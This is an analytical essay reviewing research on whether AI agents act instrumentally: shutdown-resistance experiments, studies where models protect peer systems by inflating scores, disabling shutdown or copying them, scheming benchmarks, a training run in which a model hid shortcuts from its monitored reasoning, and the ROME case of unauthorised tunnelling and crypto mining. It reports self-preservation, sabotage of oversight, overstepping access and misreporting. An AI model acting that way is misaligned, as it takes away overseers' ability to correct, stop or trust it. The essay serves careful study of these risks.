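The best-known dispute about prompts concerns an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade gave models a series of easy maths problems on a computer they operated through text commands. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It could ask anyway and leave the series unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown program.

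In Palisade's first tests, from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Some models did so even when the prompt told them to allow it. OpenAI's codex-mini, for example, prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told to allow it even if its task was unfinished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when told to allow shutdown, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without that instruction. The models faced the same task and prompts, so differences between the models themselves, probably in their training, also affected the results.

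*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended Palisade's work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

The rates depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, and on where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, usually written by an application's developer, than in the user's message. This is odd because OpenAI, for one, trains its models to give developers' instructions priority.

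### Was the instruction ambiguous?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined a similar set-up in July 2025. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, the only response they counted as compliance.

| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
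| A shutdown may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted harmless responses, such as submitting answers early or saving them, as non-compliance. The 93% of runs in which Gemini did not comply may therefore include harmless responses as well as sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

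The team also read Gemini's written reasoning, which is useful but imperfect evidence of why a model acts. Whenever Gemini was told to expect a shutdown and did not comply, it wrote that it had to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume the voice is part of the puzzle.

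The wording that raised compliance from 84% to 100% gave shutdown priority over all other instructions. It also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the improvement may therefore come from explaining how to comply. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini no longer resisted in any of 500 samples, so the true rate of resistance for that exact prompt is probably below about 0.6%.

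A small independent replication supports the main result. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant used Palisade's code and measure to test o4-mini 100 times with each wording. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's system-prompt instruction, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample, and in no runs with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. The difference between 15% and zero is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 100 runs, but the project tested only one model and changed several parts of the prompt at once.

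Some clarifications work less well. Palisade's clearer prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when the DeepMind team tried those prompts in its own environment, they were less effective than the team's wording. Instructions that seem equally clear to a person can have quite different effects on a model.

Gerson and Aditya report a similar case from 2026 in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. DeepSeek R1 read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, and it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. It often quoted a sentence about determining whether it could be deployed and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After the researchers clarified the user's intent, the rate fell to 4–7%.

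Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about intent caused all of the original behaviour. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the revised prompts also made the consequences of a high score less prominent, in one version by marking the passage about them as one that models should ignore. A model that was underperforming in order to be deployed might have stopped for that reason. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by stating that the user wants an honest score while leaving the consequences as prominent as before.

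### Does obeying an instruction show that there was no motive?

Google DeepMind's researchers think ambiguity explains their results better than a survival drive does. Critics commenting on the post say this is the wrong contrast. One argued that o3 and Gemini may recognise that staying on helps with the task, but give explicit instructions more weight. Another thought the original warning was already clear enough. It would be strange, for example, for someone to hide their pen during a maths quiz after being told to let others take it.

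In the button example, pressing without the bonus was worth 0.236 more than walking straight to the goal. A penalty of 0.3 for pressing would make the agent stop, but this would not mean that it had been pressing for some reason other than that gain. A firm instruction could likewise make a language model change its behavior without revealing why it had acted as it did before. The DeepMind team acknowledges that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain.

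Palisade's early tests weakly support the same conclusion. Every model Palisade tested resisted shutdown more often when warned that it would never run again. Google DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model had no effect once the prompt gave priority to shutdown. A threat may matter only when the prompt leaves open whether shutdown takes priority, although Palisade suspected that models recognised its warning as fiction.

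Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning can both be part of the explanation. The ambiguous instruction helps explain why a model put the maths problems ahead of the shutdown, and instrumental reasoning explains why it then interfered with the shutdown program. All three models complied when the shutdown came after the task, when interfering would no longer have helped them complete it. A simple habit of disabling shutdown programs would have persisted in that case. Still, the design left little for a model to discover, since it supplied the task, the threat to the task and a shutdown program that the model could reach.

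### Narrow and general instrumental convergence

One of the DeepMind researchers responded to the critics by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model blocks shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. In the general kind, reinforcement learning has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override it. The researcher thinks narrow convergence and instruction-following fully explain the shutdown results.

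The critic replied that the narrow kind is dangerous enough. Because continuing to run helps with so many tasks, a model could work out in each new session that it should avoid shutdown, even if it had no lasting drive to survive.

They disagree most about what developers can do. The DeepMind researcher is less worried if a model's goals come from its prompt, because developers can put an overriding constraint there too. The critic expects such constraints to fail in the long run, because a prompt that forbids one harmful means leaves others open. But neither expected that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would stop the behaviour in Palisade's set-up. The DeepMind researcher thought this was because the model did not know what the user intended.

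An experiment on general convergence needs a shutdown that doesn't interfere with any assigned task. Google DeepMind's condition with the shutdown at the end comes close, and the models complied every time, which is evidence against a strong general tendency to resist shutdown. But the prompt asked them to shut down, so they could still have a weaker tendency that the request overrode.

A more sensitive test would give the model two equally good ways to finish a job, one of which shuts the model down afterwards, without telling it which to choose. The researchers would vary the job and the order of the options, and run a comparison in which an unrelated machine shuts down instead. A model with only the narrow kind should have no reason to prefer either option. If the model consistently chose the option that kept it running, but showed no such preference for keeping the other machine running,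 that would suggest the general kind. To tell whether the preference came from reinforcement learning or from imitating human writing, the researchers would also need to compare versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning.

A commenter proposed another experiment, in which the conflicting goal would come from fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) instead of the prompt. One of the DeepMind researchers expected this to produce more resistance. The experiment would show whether goals from training have the same effect as goals in a prompt. However, if shutdown would obstruct the trained goal, the resistance could still be the narrow kind.

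### Prompts that stress the goal

Some earlier tests that produced blackmail or sabotage used prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Another Google DeepMind team published research in March 2026 on prompts without such language. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The team also found that companies almost never use such language in their own prompts.

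This finding seems to show that the designers supplied the behaviour by suggesting it in the prompt, but instrumental reasoning could also explain it. An agent that schemes as a means to a goal should scheme more when the goal matters more, so both explanations predict that stressing the goal will increase scheming. Researchers could tell them apart by stressing the goal in situations where scheming would not help. If scheming increased there too, the wording would probably be prompting misbehaviour in general.

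*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) separately varied how useful a shortcut was and how strongly the model was told that success mattered. Ten models did seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. For example, a model could prevent a cloud service from slowing down by taking credits from another team without approval. The models took the shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Making the official procedure impossible to complete raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

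The models took forbidden shortcuts mainly when they had no other way to finish, which is consistent with using the shortcuts as a means of finishing the task. Even then, they didn't take the shortcut in most runs. These results don't contradict the March study, because the shortcuts did not have to be covert and the emphasis took a different form. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with the March study's. They describe that study as finding little scheming in realistic conditions but high sensitivity to prompt wording that promotes agency.

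*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates of scheming. The four models in this comparison schemed in 22% to 32% of runs when the prompt gave them no long-term goal, and in 74% to 81% when it gave them one. But the goals were aims such as self-preservation and influence. One prompt, for example, told the model to make sure its operators would keep using it. A model that is directly assigned such convergent aims does not have to discover them.

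The 22% to 32% figure is more interesting because no prompt assigned those aims, but it probably overestimates ordinary behaviour. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint in an earlier round. Their automated judge's published scores also imply that it flagged every run in a sample checked by people, including the 17% that those people considered innocent.

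### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) seems to show a strategy that serves no assigned goal. The study tested eight models in situations where doing the job properly would cause another AI system, the peer, to be shut down. In one scenario, a model had to score a peer's work, and company policy was to shut down any system that scored below a threshold. The prompt never told the model to protect the peer, but all eight models sometimes did so, for example by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown or copying the peer to another server.

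The rates varied with the supposed history between the two systems. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with which it had a good history. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one.

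Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts contained no language stressing the importance of the assigned task. This is true in that they did not present the task as vital, but the researchers added a standard ending to their prompts that urged the model to keep working until the task was complete and told it, "You do not need permission to complete an assigned task." The supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the team's follow-up study, reproduces this ending. The team added it to improve tool use but also calls it "agency-eliciting", and the follow-up includes a control without it.

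The standard ending could have encouraged models to act independently, and such encouragement was one of the most influential features in Järviniemi and colleagues' study. But the ending is a poor explanation for why models protected the peer. Their assigned task was to score the peer accurately or follow the file-transfer rules, so a push to finish it should have worked against protecting the peer.

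The researchers supplied other cues that pointed towards protection. They told the model to read a memory file, which in the friendly condition described 47 rounds of games with the peer and a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. In a human story, such a detail would usually matter later. The scenarios also gave the model the means to protect the peer. When the memory described an uncooperative peer, models still protected it to some extent, so the friendly history was not the only cause.

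A 2026 replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and mostly confirmed that they protected friendlier peers more, though the size of the effect was less stable. Rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from those in the original study by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it ran that model again.

The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates did not differ significantly between the two versions, so loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation. The result fits a broader reluctance to harm somebody with whom the model has a good relationship. A model could learn this reluctance from human writing or from training that rewards kindness, without working out that keeping the peer running would be useful.

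The original team does not claim to know the cause. Song's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve peers. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes Potter saying the team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The study is good evidence that models act on considerations nobody assigned them, but weak evidence of instrumental reasoning, because it does not identify a further goal that the peer's survival would serve.

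### Looking for the source in training

Outsiders cannot rerun the training of GPT-5.2 or Gemini, but some developers publish versions of their models from several stages of training. The replication team tested three such versions of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, from different points after pretraining. It added together the rates of four kinds of peer-protecting misbehaviour and found totals of 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. The mix changed more than the total, with copying the peer elsewhere falling from 9.1 to 2.8 and behaving differently when unobserved rising from 0.7 to 5.0.

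The first of these versions had learned from example conversations but had not gone through the later stages. It already showed the behaviour, so the later stages cannot have created it in this model. The behaviour must have come from the pretraining text, the example conversations or the prompt, but the team could not separate their effects because the version from before the example conversations could not use tools. Larger models may differ, especially those trained with far more reinforcement learning on long tasks.

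A developer could test the effect of pretraining directly by training two otherwise identical models, one of them on text with everything about machines that resist shutdown removed. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning on tasks with obstacles but no shutdowns, and face a shutdown only in the final test. If only the model trained on the full text resisted, the removed text would have supplied something necessary for the strategy. If both resisted, the model trained on the filtered text must have applied more general knowledge about goals and obstacles, which would be much closer to discovering the strategy for itself.

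## Can an agent's internal workings show that it uses something as a means?

In the strong sense of "instrumental", the agent itself represents one thing as a means to another. Behavioural tests can make this likely but can't prove it, because an agent with a large enough set of habits would pass the same tests. Researchers have therefore started looking inside trained networks, and in 2025 they found direct evidence that one of them plans ahead.

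### Why habits can pass any test

The button agent's two-line rule about the red lamp can be extended to pass further tests. If the researchers add a test in which a grey goal is worth nothing, the rule "press if the lamp is red and the goal is not grey" passes both tests. Each new test needs only another condition. Twenty such signals have about a million combinations, and a table with one line for each could match a planner in all of them.

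A table like that becomes less plausible as the agent is tested in more new situations, since it can't have practised in situations it has never met. But a dozen rules of thumb might still give the right answer almost everywhere, and nobody could tell from the agent's behaviour until it met a case where the rules failed.

### An agent that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent built without a simulator of the game or a search procedure. Each of the three layers in its network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move. The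 agent trained on 250 million moves.

The agent behaved as if it were planning. For example, it solved more levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. A simple lookup table could not explain its success, because a single layout with 30 open squares allows over 700,000 arrangements of the agent and the boxes, and the agent can solve unfamiliar layouts. But it could still have been following complicated rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for plans, signs that the agent evaluated them, and evidence that they affected its moves.

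They used probes to find the plans. Probes are small classifiers trained to extract one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe received the 32 numbers stored at that position and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would next step onto the square.

In the middle layer, the box probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, and the movement probes scored between 0.82 and 0.83. A perfect score is 1, and both missed pushes and false alarms lower it. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the correct answer is "never" for about nine squares in ten. To test how much could be predicted from the visible board alone, the researchers trained probes on the board. With a square and its eight neighbours as input, these scored only 0.40 to 0.42 for boxes,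 while probes reading the same nine positions in memory scored 0.93 to 0.94.

The method can also give a negative result. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stored a list of its next ten moves. Much larger probes, which read a layer's whole memory, predicted those moves only modestly better than probes that read the board. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of arrows instead of a list of moves.

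### How the plan forms

The arrows usually form routes on the board from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at a time, each forward from a box and backward from a target until the two ends meet. In one level, the agent's first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. After a few updates, the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes changed to lead elsewhere.

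These are selected examples, but the researchers also measured the effect of extra time. When they held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 games, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what it went on to do. In another set of levels, the agent had to notice that an obvious first push would block a corridor it needed later. To solve at least half of these levels, it needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long and three extra steps when it was fourteen. This is what we would expect if the agent searches backward from the far end.

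### Changing the plan from outside

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They used levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. In the agent's memory, they marked the squares on the short route as ones it would never use and added a direction at the start of the longer route. They made each edit by adding the probe's 32 numbers for "never" or for a direction to the 32 numbers already stored at that square. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

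| What the edit changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random numbers matters because almost any disturbance to the memory sometimes diverted the agent. The results with random numbers also varied widely between sets of numbers, so the box result in the first layer is the least convincing. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses the arrows to decide where to go.

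A further experiment comes closest to showing that the agent uses something as a means. In 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target would permanently block the corridor, so the agent had to move it aside first. Without extra time, the agent solved none of these levels. The researchers then edited the agent's memory to mark the mouth of the corridor as a square it would step onto, without changing its plan for the box. When they made this edit in the middle layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

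The researchers had supplied the intention to enter the corridor, and the network added the step of clearing it. Even if the agent had only learned never to push a box onto a square it is about to cross, as a sceptic could argue, that rule depends on the agent's own plan as well as what is on the board. Much of using something as a means consists of adjusting one part of a plan to serve another.

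### Why an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe

A probe shows only that information is present. Suppose a probe can read "interruption likely" from the button agent's memory whenever the lamp is red. The memory may contain only a trace of the lamp's colour, while another part of the network triggers the button press habitually. If researchers change the memory to "interruption unlikely" while leaving the lamp red, and the agent stops pressing, it was relying on that information.

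This difference can matter in practice. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes language models that learned to report on their own internal states. After ordinary fine-tuning they scored well, but they failed when researchers altered the states directly. The models were apparently basing their reports on something other than those states, a problem called causal bypass.

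A weakness of interventions is that they can push a network into a condition that never occurs naturally. Bush and colleagues found that edits worked less well when they were too strong. Small edits with specific, predicted effects are therefore more informative than large ones that merely change the agent's behavior.

### What the Sokoban result leaves open

The arrows did not always update when the board changed. In five published examples where a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another way each time. In five where a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, it changed its plan in only three. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops searching. A frozen-policy test using only those two failures would have made the agent appear to act out of habit.

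The study also found signs of planning in agents with other designs, and preliminary signs in a small version of Pac-Man. Bush and colleagues mention a 2024 study that found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. They do not settle whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Sokoban is unusually favourable for planning because its boxes and targets give a search obvious places to start and the agent's memory has the same layout as the board.

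Pushing boxes is also the affordance that Sokoban's designers supplied and meant players to plan with. Combining pushes into a clever route is different from finding a use for boxes that nobody foresaw, such as surfing on them. An agent can plan to use a quirk of the simulator only if its network has already learned, possibly by accident, that the quirk exists. Planning might therefore explain how an agent exploits an incidental affordance, but not how it found one.

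Researchers could study this by adding a flaw to Sokoban, such as a type of wall that lets boxes through. The agent would encounter the flaw in simple levels during training, then face harder levels that it could solve only by combining the flaw with several ordinary pushes. If the complete route appeared in the agent's memory before its first move, the agent would have worked out a new use for the flaw in advance.

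Even then, the researchers would have to know what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose the concept "will push a box off this square" before training their probes. Nobody would have chosen "will ride on this box" before seeing hide-and-seek agents do it.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Planning requires some way of predicting what actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to make such predictions, whatever its design.

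The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent can see the full state, has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It receives as input a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

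Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. Anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot on a slippery floor might have to choose between moving left successfully at most 70 times in 100 attempts and doing so more than 70 times. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. Raising the number until the choice flips gives an estimate of how slippery the floor is. If moving left works 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 for n = 11 and 0.06 for n = 101.

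Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

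The theorem does not show whether an agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses that model. A huge table listing the best action for every goal would meet all the theorem's assumptions, and its entries would encode the model too. A set of habits broad enough to serve every goal would therefore have to contain the same knowledge of the world as a planner.

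The guarantee is also of little use for the hide-and-seek agents, because they had one fixed objective per team and could not take other goals as input. It is weakest for rare effects. If a quirk works once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly five times that probability, so a very capable agent could be unaware of the quirk.

Richens and colleagues also object to a common intervention test, in which researchers edit an agent's internal picture of the world and take sensible changes in its behaviour as proof of a world model. They argue that expecting sensible adaptation to every edit comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. This objection applies less to the Sokoban study, because it tests whether particular arrows affect particular moves.

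### Can a language model's written reasoning show its motives?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may reveal a plan without the use of probes. Google DeepMind relied partly on such text when it interpreted Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to shutdown. But the text is also an output of the network, and training can change it independently of the model's actions.

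*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google discovered by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

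If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, words about shortcuts stayed about as common as before, so the penalty probably suppressed them. This was a small run and not part of any released model, but it shows that a model can stop writing about a strategy while continuing to use it.

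Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model used a strategy than that it didn't. If a model writes that it will disable a shutdown program to finish its task, that is real evidence of instrumental reasoning, though the model could also be repeating a familiar story. A model may also disable the program for that reason without writing it down.

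Training a model so that its written steps match its internal computation more closely can change either the steps or the computation. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains models this way and uses interventions to tell the two effects apart. In two-digit multiplication, in cases where the computation appeared to have changed, the rate at which the answer depended on the intermediate products rose from 29% to 72%, so the models had begun to calculate in the way they described. For factual questions that needed two steps, the corresponding rate barely moved, from 61.2% to 62.7%, so the models had changed their descriptions and kept the same computation.

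Written reasoning may also become less complete. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. The Sokoban agent is a small example of unwritten reasoning, since it revised whole routes between moves. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's alignment team describes model reasoning as "relatively transparent" for now and says it aims to prolong that period.

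As long as the reasoning remains readable, researchers can intervene on it much as Bush and colleagues did on the arrows. They could take a run in which a model wrote that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and then sabotaged the shutdown program. They could replace that sentence with one saying that the task was already complete, and let the model continue from there. If the model then left the shutdown program alone, but still sabotaged it after an irrelevant replacement of the same length, the original sentence probably helped cause the sabotage.

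## What do surprising anecdotes show, given how they are selected?

People usually hear about a surprising agent through a video, a news story or a paragraph in a technical paper that describes one run. Few see the experiments that could show whether the agent's behavior was a means to a goal or a habit. The run may have happened as described, but somebody picked it because it was surprising, so it is a poor guide to how often agents behave that way. Details also change as people retell a story, as happened with one that spread in March 2026.

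### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a language model that completes tasks by running code and using software tools. Most of the paper covers infrastructure, training methods and benchmark scores. In a short section on safety data, the team reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from its training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

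The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs and coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and executing code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the relevant actions. In the most striking instance, it opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. The team also saw it mine cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for other work. The prompts contained no request for either, and the team called them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning.

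The match between the firewall's records and the model's logs is real evidence, because two systems recorded the events separately. But the section omits most of what a reader would need to interpret the events, including the number of runs, the number with violations, the tasks the agent was doing and any excerpt from its logs. It also has no comparison group, such as the same tasks given to a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The team analysed its logs statistically but reports only the resulting categories of risk, without numbers.

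It is also unclear which model acted. The section places the events "during iterative RL optimization", which suggests ROME, but never names ROME as the agent. It opens with the team generating example runs for its training data, and elsewhere the paper says that other models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, produced many of these examples. If one of those models was responsible, ROME's reinforcement learning can't have produced the behaviour.

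The phrase "instrumental side effects" adds to the confusion, because Ward and colleagues' definition of intention treats a means and a side effect as opposites. An agent that mined coins to pay for more computing power would be using mining as a means. The team writes that the actions were not required for the task and names no purpose they served. "Instrumental" may only mean that the actions happened while the agent was using its tools.

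### How the story changed on the way

The incident became news about two months after the paper became public. On 7 March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that an agent "went rogue and started a side hustle". The article concludes that agents going beyond their prompts are "no longer rare", but *Let It Flow* gives no rate, and the article's other cases are also striking single stories.

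A day later, The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) described the mining attempt as spontaneous. On 9 March, Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected it to the "convergent instrumental goals" that safety researchers have long warned about, and quoted Axios on cryptocurrency as a way into the economy. *Let It Flow* does not report that the agent wanted money or power for some further end, but readers of this coverage could easily conclude that it did.

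Other details changed too. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported that nobody saw the behaviour in the training stage, whereas the team had written that its first warning came from the firewall and not from its training curves. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* mentioned that the violations recurred over several runs, a useful fact that Axios and Semafor left out. All of these outlets took the agent to be ROME.

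The story then entered a reference source, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), the monitor's entry on ROME, states that ROME "autonomously mined cryptocurrency" and includes a summary that the site labels as AI-generated. The entry's explanation of why this counts as an incident begins with a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. That lawsuit has nothing to do with ROME, but Axios mentions a lawsuit like it at the end of its article, so the software probably classified a news story instead of the paper. A researcher who cites the database could be three steps removed from the only people who saw the logs.

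### What critics asked

*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, went further than the press by claiming that the model had concluded that money would help it complete its task. Commenters objected that this motive was not in the paper. One pointed out that the incident appears in the section on data, which raises the possibility that a teacher model was responsible. The post's author replied that competent researchers were unlikely to have overlooked an employee's mining program or a malicious instruction in the logs, but another commenter found such an oversight easy to imagine.

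In a separate thread, *sfv's Shortform*, a commenter asked whether the agent might have installed a malicious software package. The outside connection would be of little use to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an attacker trying to get in. The logs could look much the same whether the agent or the package opened the connection, since the agent would have started the installation itself. If the package opened it, the agent would have been careless rather than strategic. The team considered an outside compromise before it examined the logs, but the paper does not explain how the team ruled out a malicious package.

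Some LessWrong users also bet on whether the story is true. In one prediction market, "yes" wins if no significant evidence against the story appears before 2028, so a "yes" result would show only that no such evidence had appeared. One of the critics set up another market, in which "yes" wins only if significant evidence for the story appears.

### A later explanation

A commenter on the LessWrong post quoted a statement from an X account called FutureLab2025 and presented it as Alibaba's follow-up. If the statement is genuine, someone had asked the model to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, and the model departed from its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The statement also says that monitoring caught this immediately and that everything happened inside an isolated sandbox, with no effect outside it.

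If the task involved unexplained processor use, the mining would be much less surprising, because hidden mining programs are a well-known cause. The paper would still be right that the prompt did not request a miner, but the prompt would have suggested the idea. One commenter thought a teacher model might have been staging an attack for a student model to investigate.

The statement does not fit the paper well, though. The paper describes violations in several runs, graphics processors diverted to mining, and behaviour outside the intended sandbox, all of which the team at first took for an ordinary security incident. The statement describes one audit that never left its sandbox and does not mention the outside connection. An agent staging an attack might conceivably open such a connection for realism, but nobody from the team seems to have claimed this.

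The team could test this explanation by giving the same model the audit task 1,000 times, along with 1,000 ordinary coding tasks, in an isolated sandbox. If the model mined only during audits, the audit prompt would be the likely cause. If it also mined while fixing unrelated code, that prompt could not be the whole explanation.

### What can one case show about the rate?

Suppose a team runs an agent 5,000 times and each run has the same small probability, p, of producing a surprise. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one surprise is

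1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰

| True rate | Expected surprises | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |

A team that publishes its most surprising run will almost certainly have an example of the behaviour to publish at either of the two highest rates, once in a hundred runs or once in a thousand. Hearing about the case therefore barely helps a reader tell these rates apart. Someone who thought them equally likely beforehand should afterwards give the higher one a probability of about 50.2%.

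Publishing the full count of surprises would settle the matter, and the team could already calculate it without extra runs. Exactly five surprises are about 400 trillion times more likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 100. Any total up to 19 favours the lower rate, and anything above that favours the higher one.

One surprise does count against very low rates. In 5,000 runs, at least one surprise is about 20 times more likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 100,000. But this comparison assumes that readers would have heard about the team's runs even if nothing surprising had happened. If twenty teams each run an agent 5,000 times, and readers hear only from a team that saw a surprise, the relevant number is 100,000 runs. The chance of at least one surprise is then 63% even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 1.6 times higher at 1 in 1,000.

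ROME's training used more than a million recorded runs. If every run had the same chance of producing a violation, a behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 runs would have appeared about ten times. The phrase "multiple runs" could therefore describe either a very rare behaviour or a common one, and Axios could not tell from the paper whether the behaviour was rare.

### An incident with counts

Investigators looked much more closely at an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the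 agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

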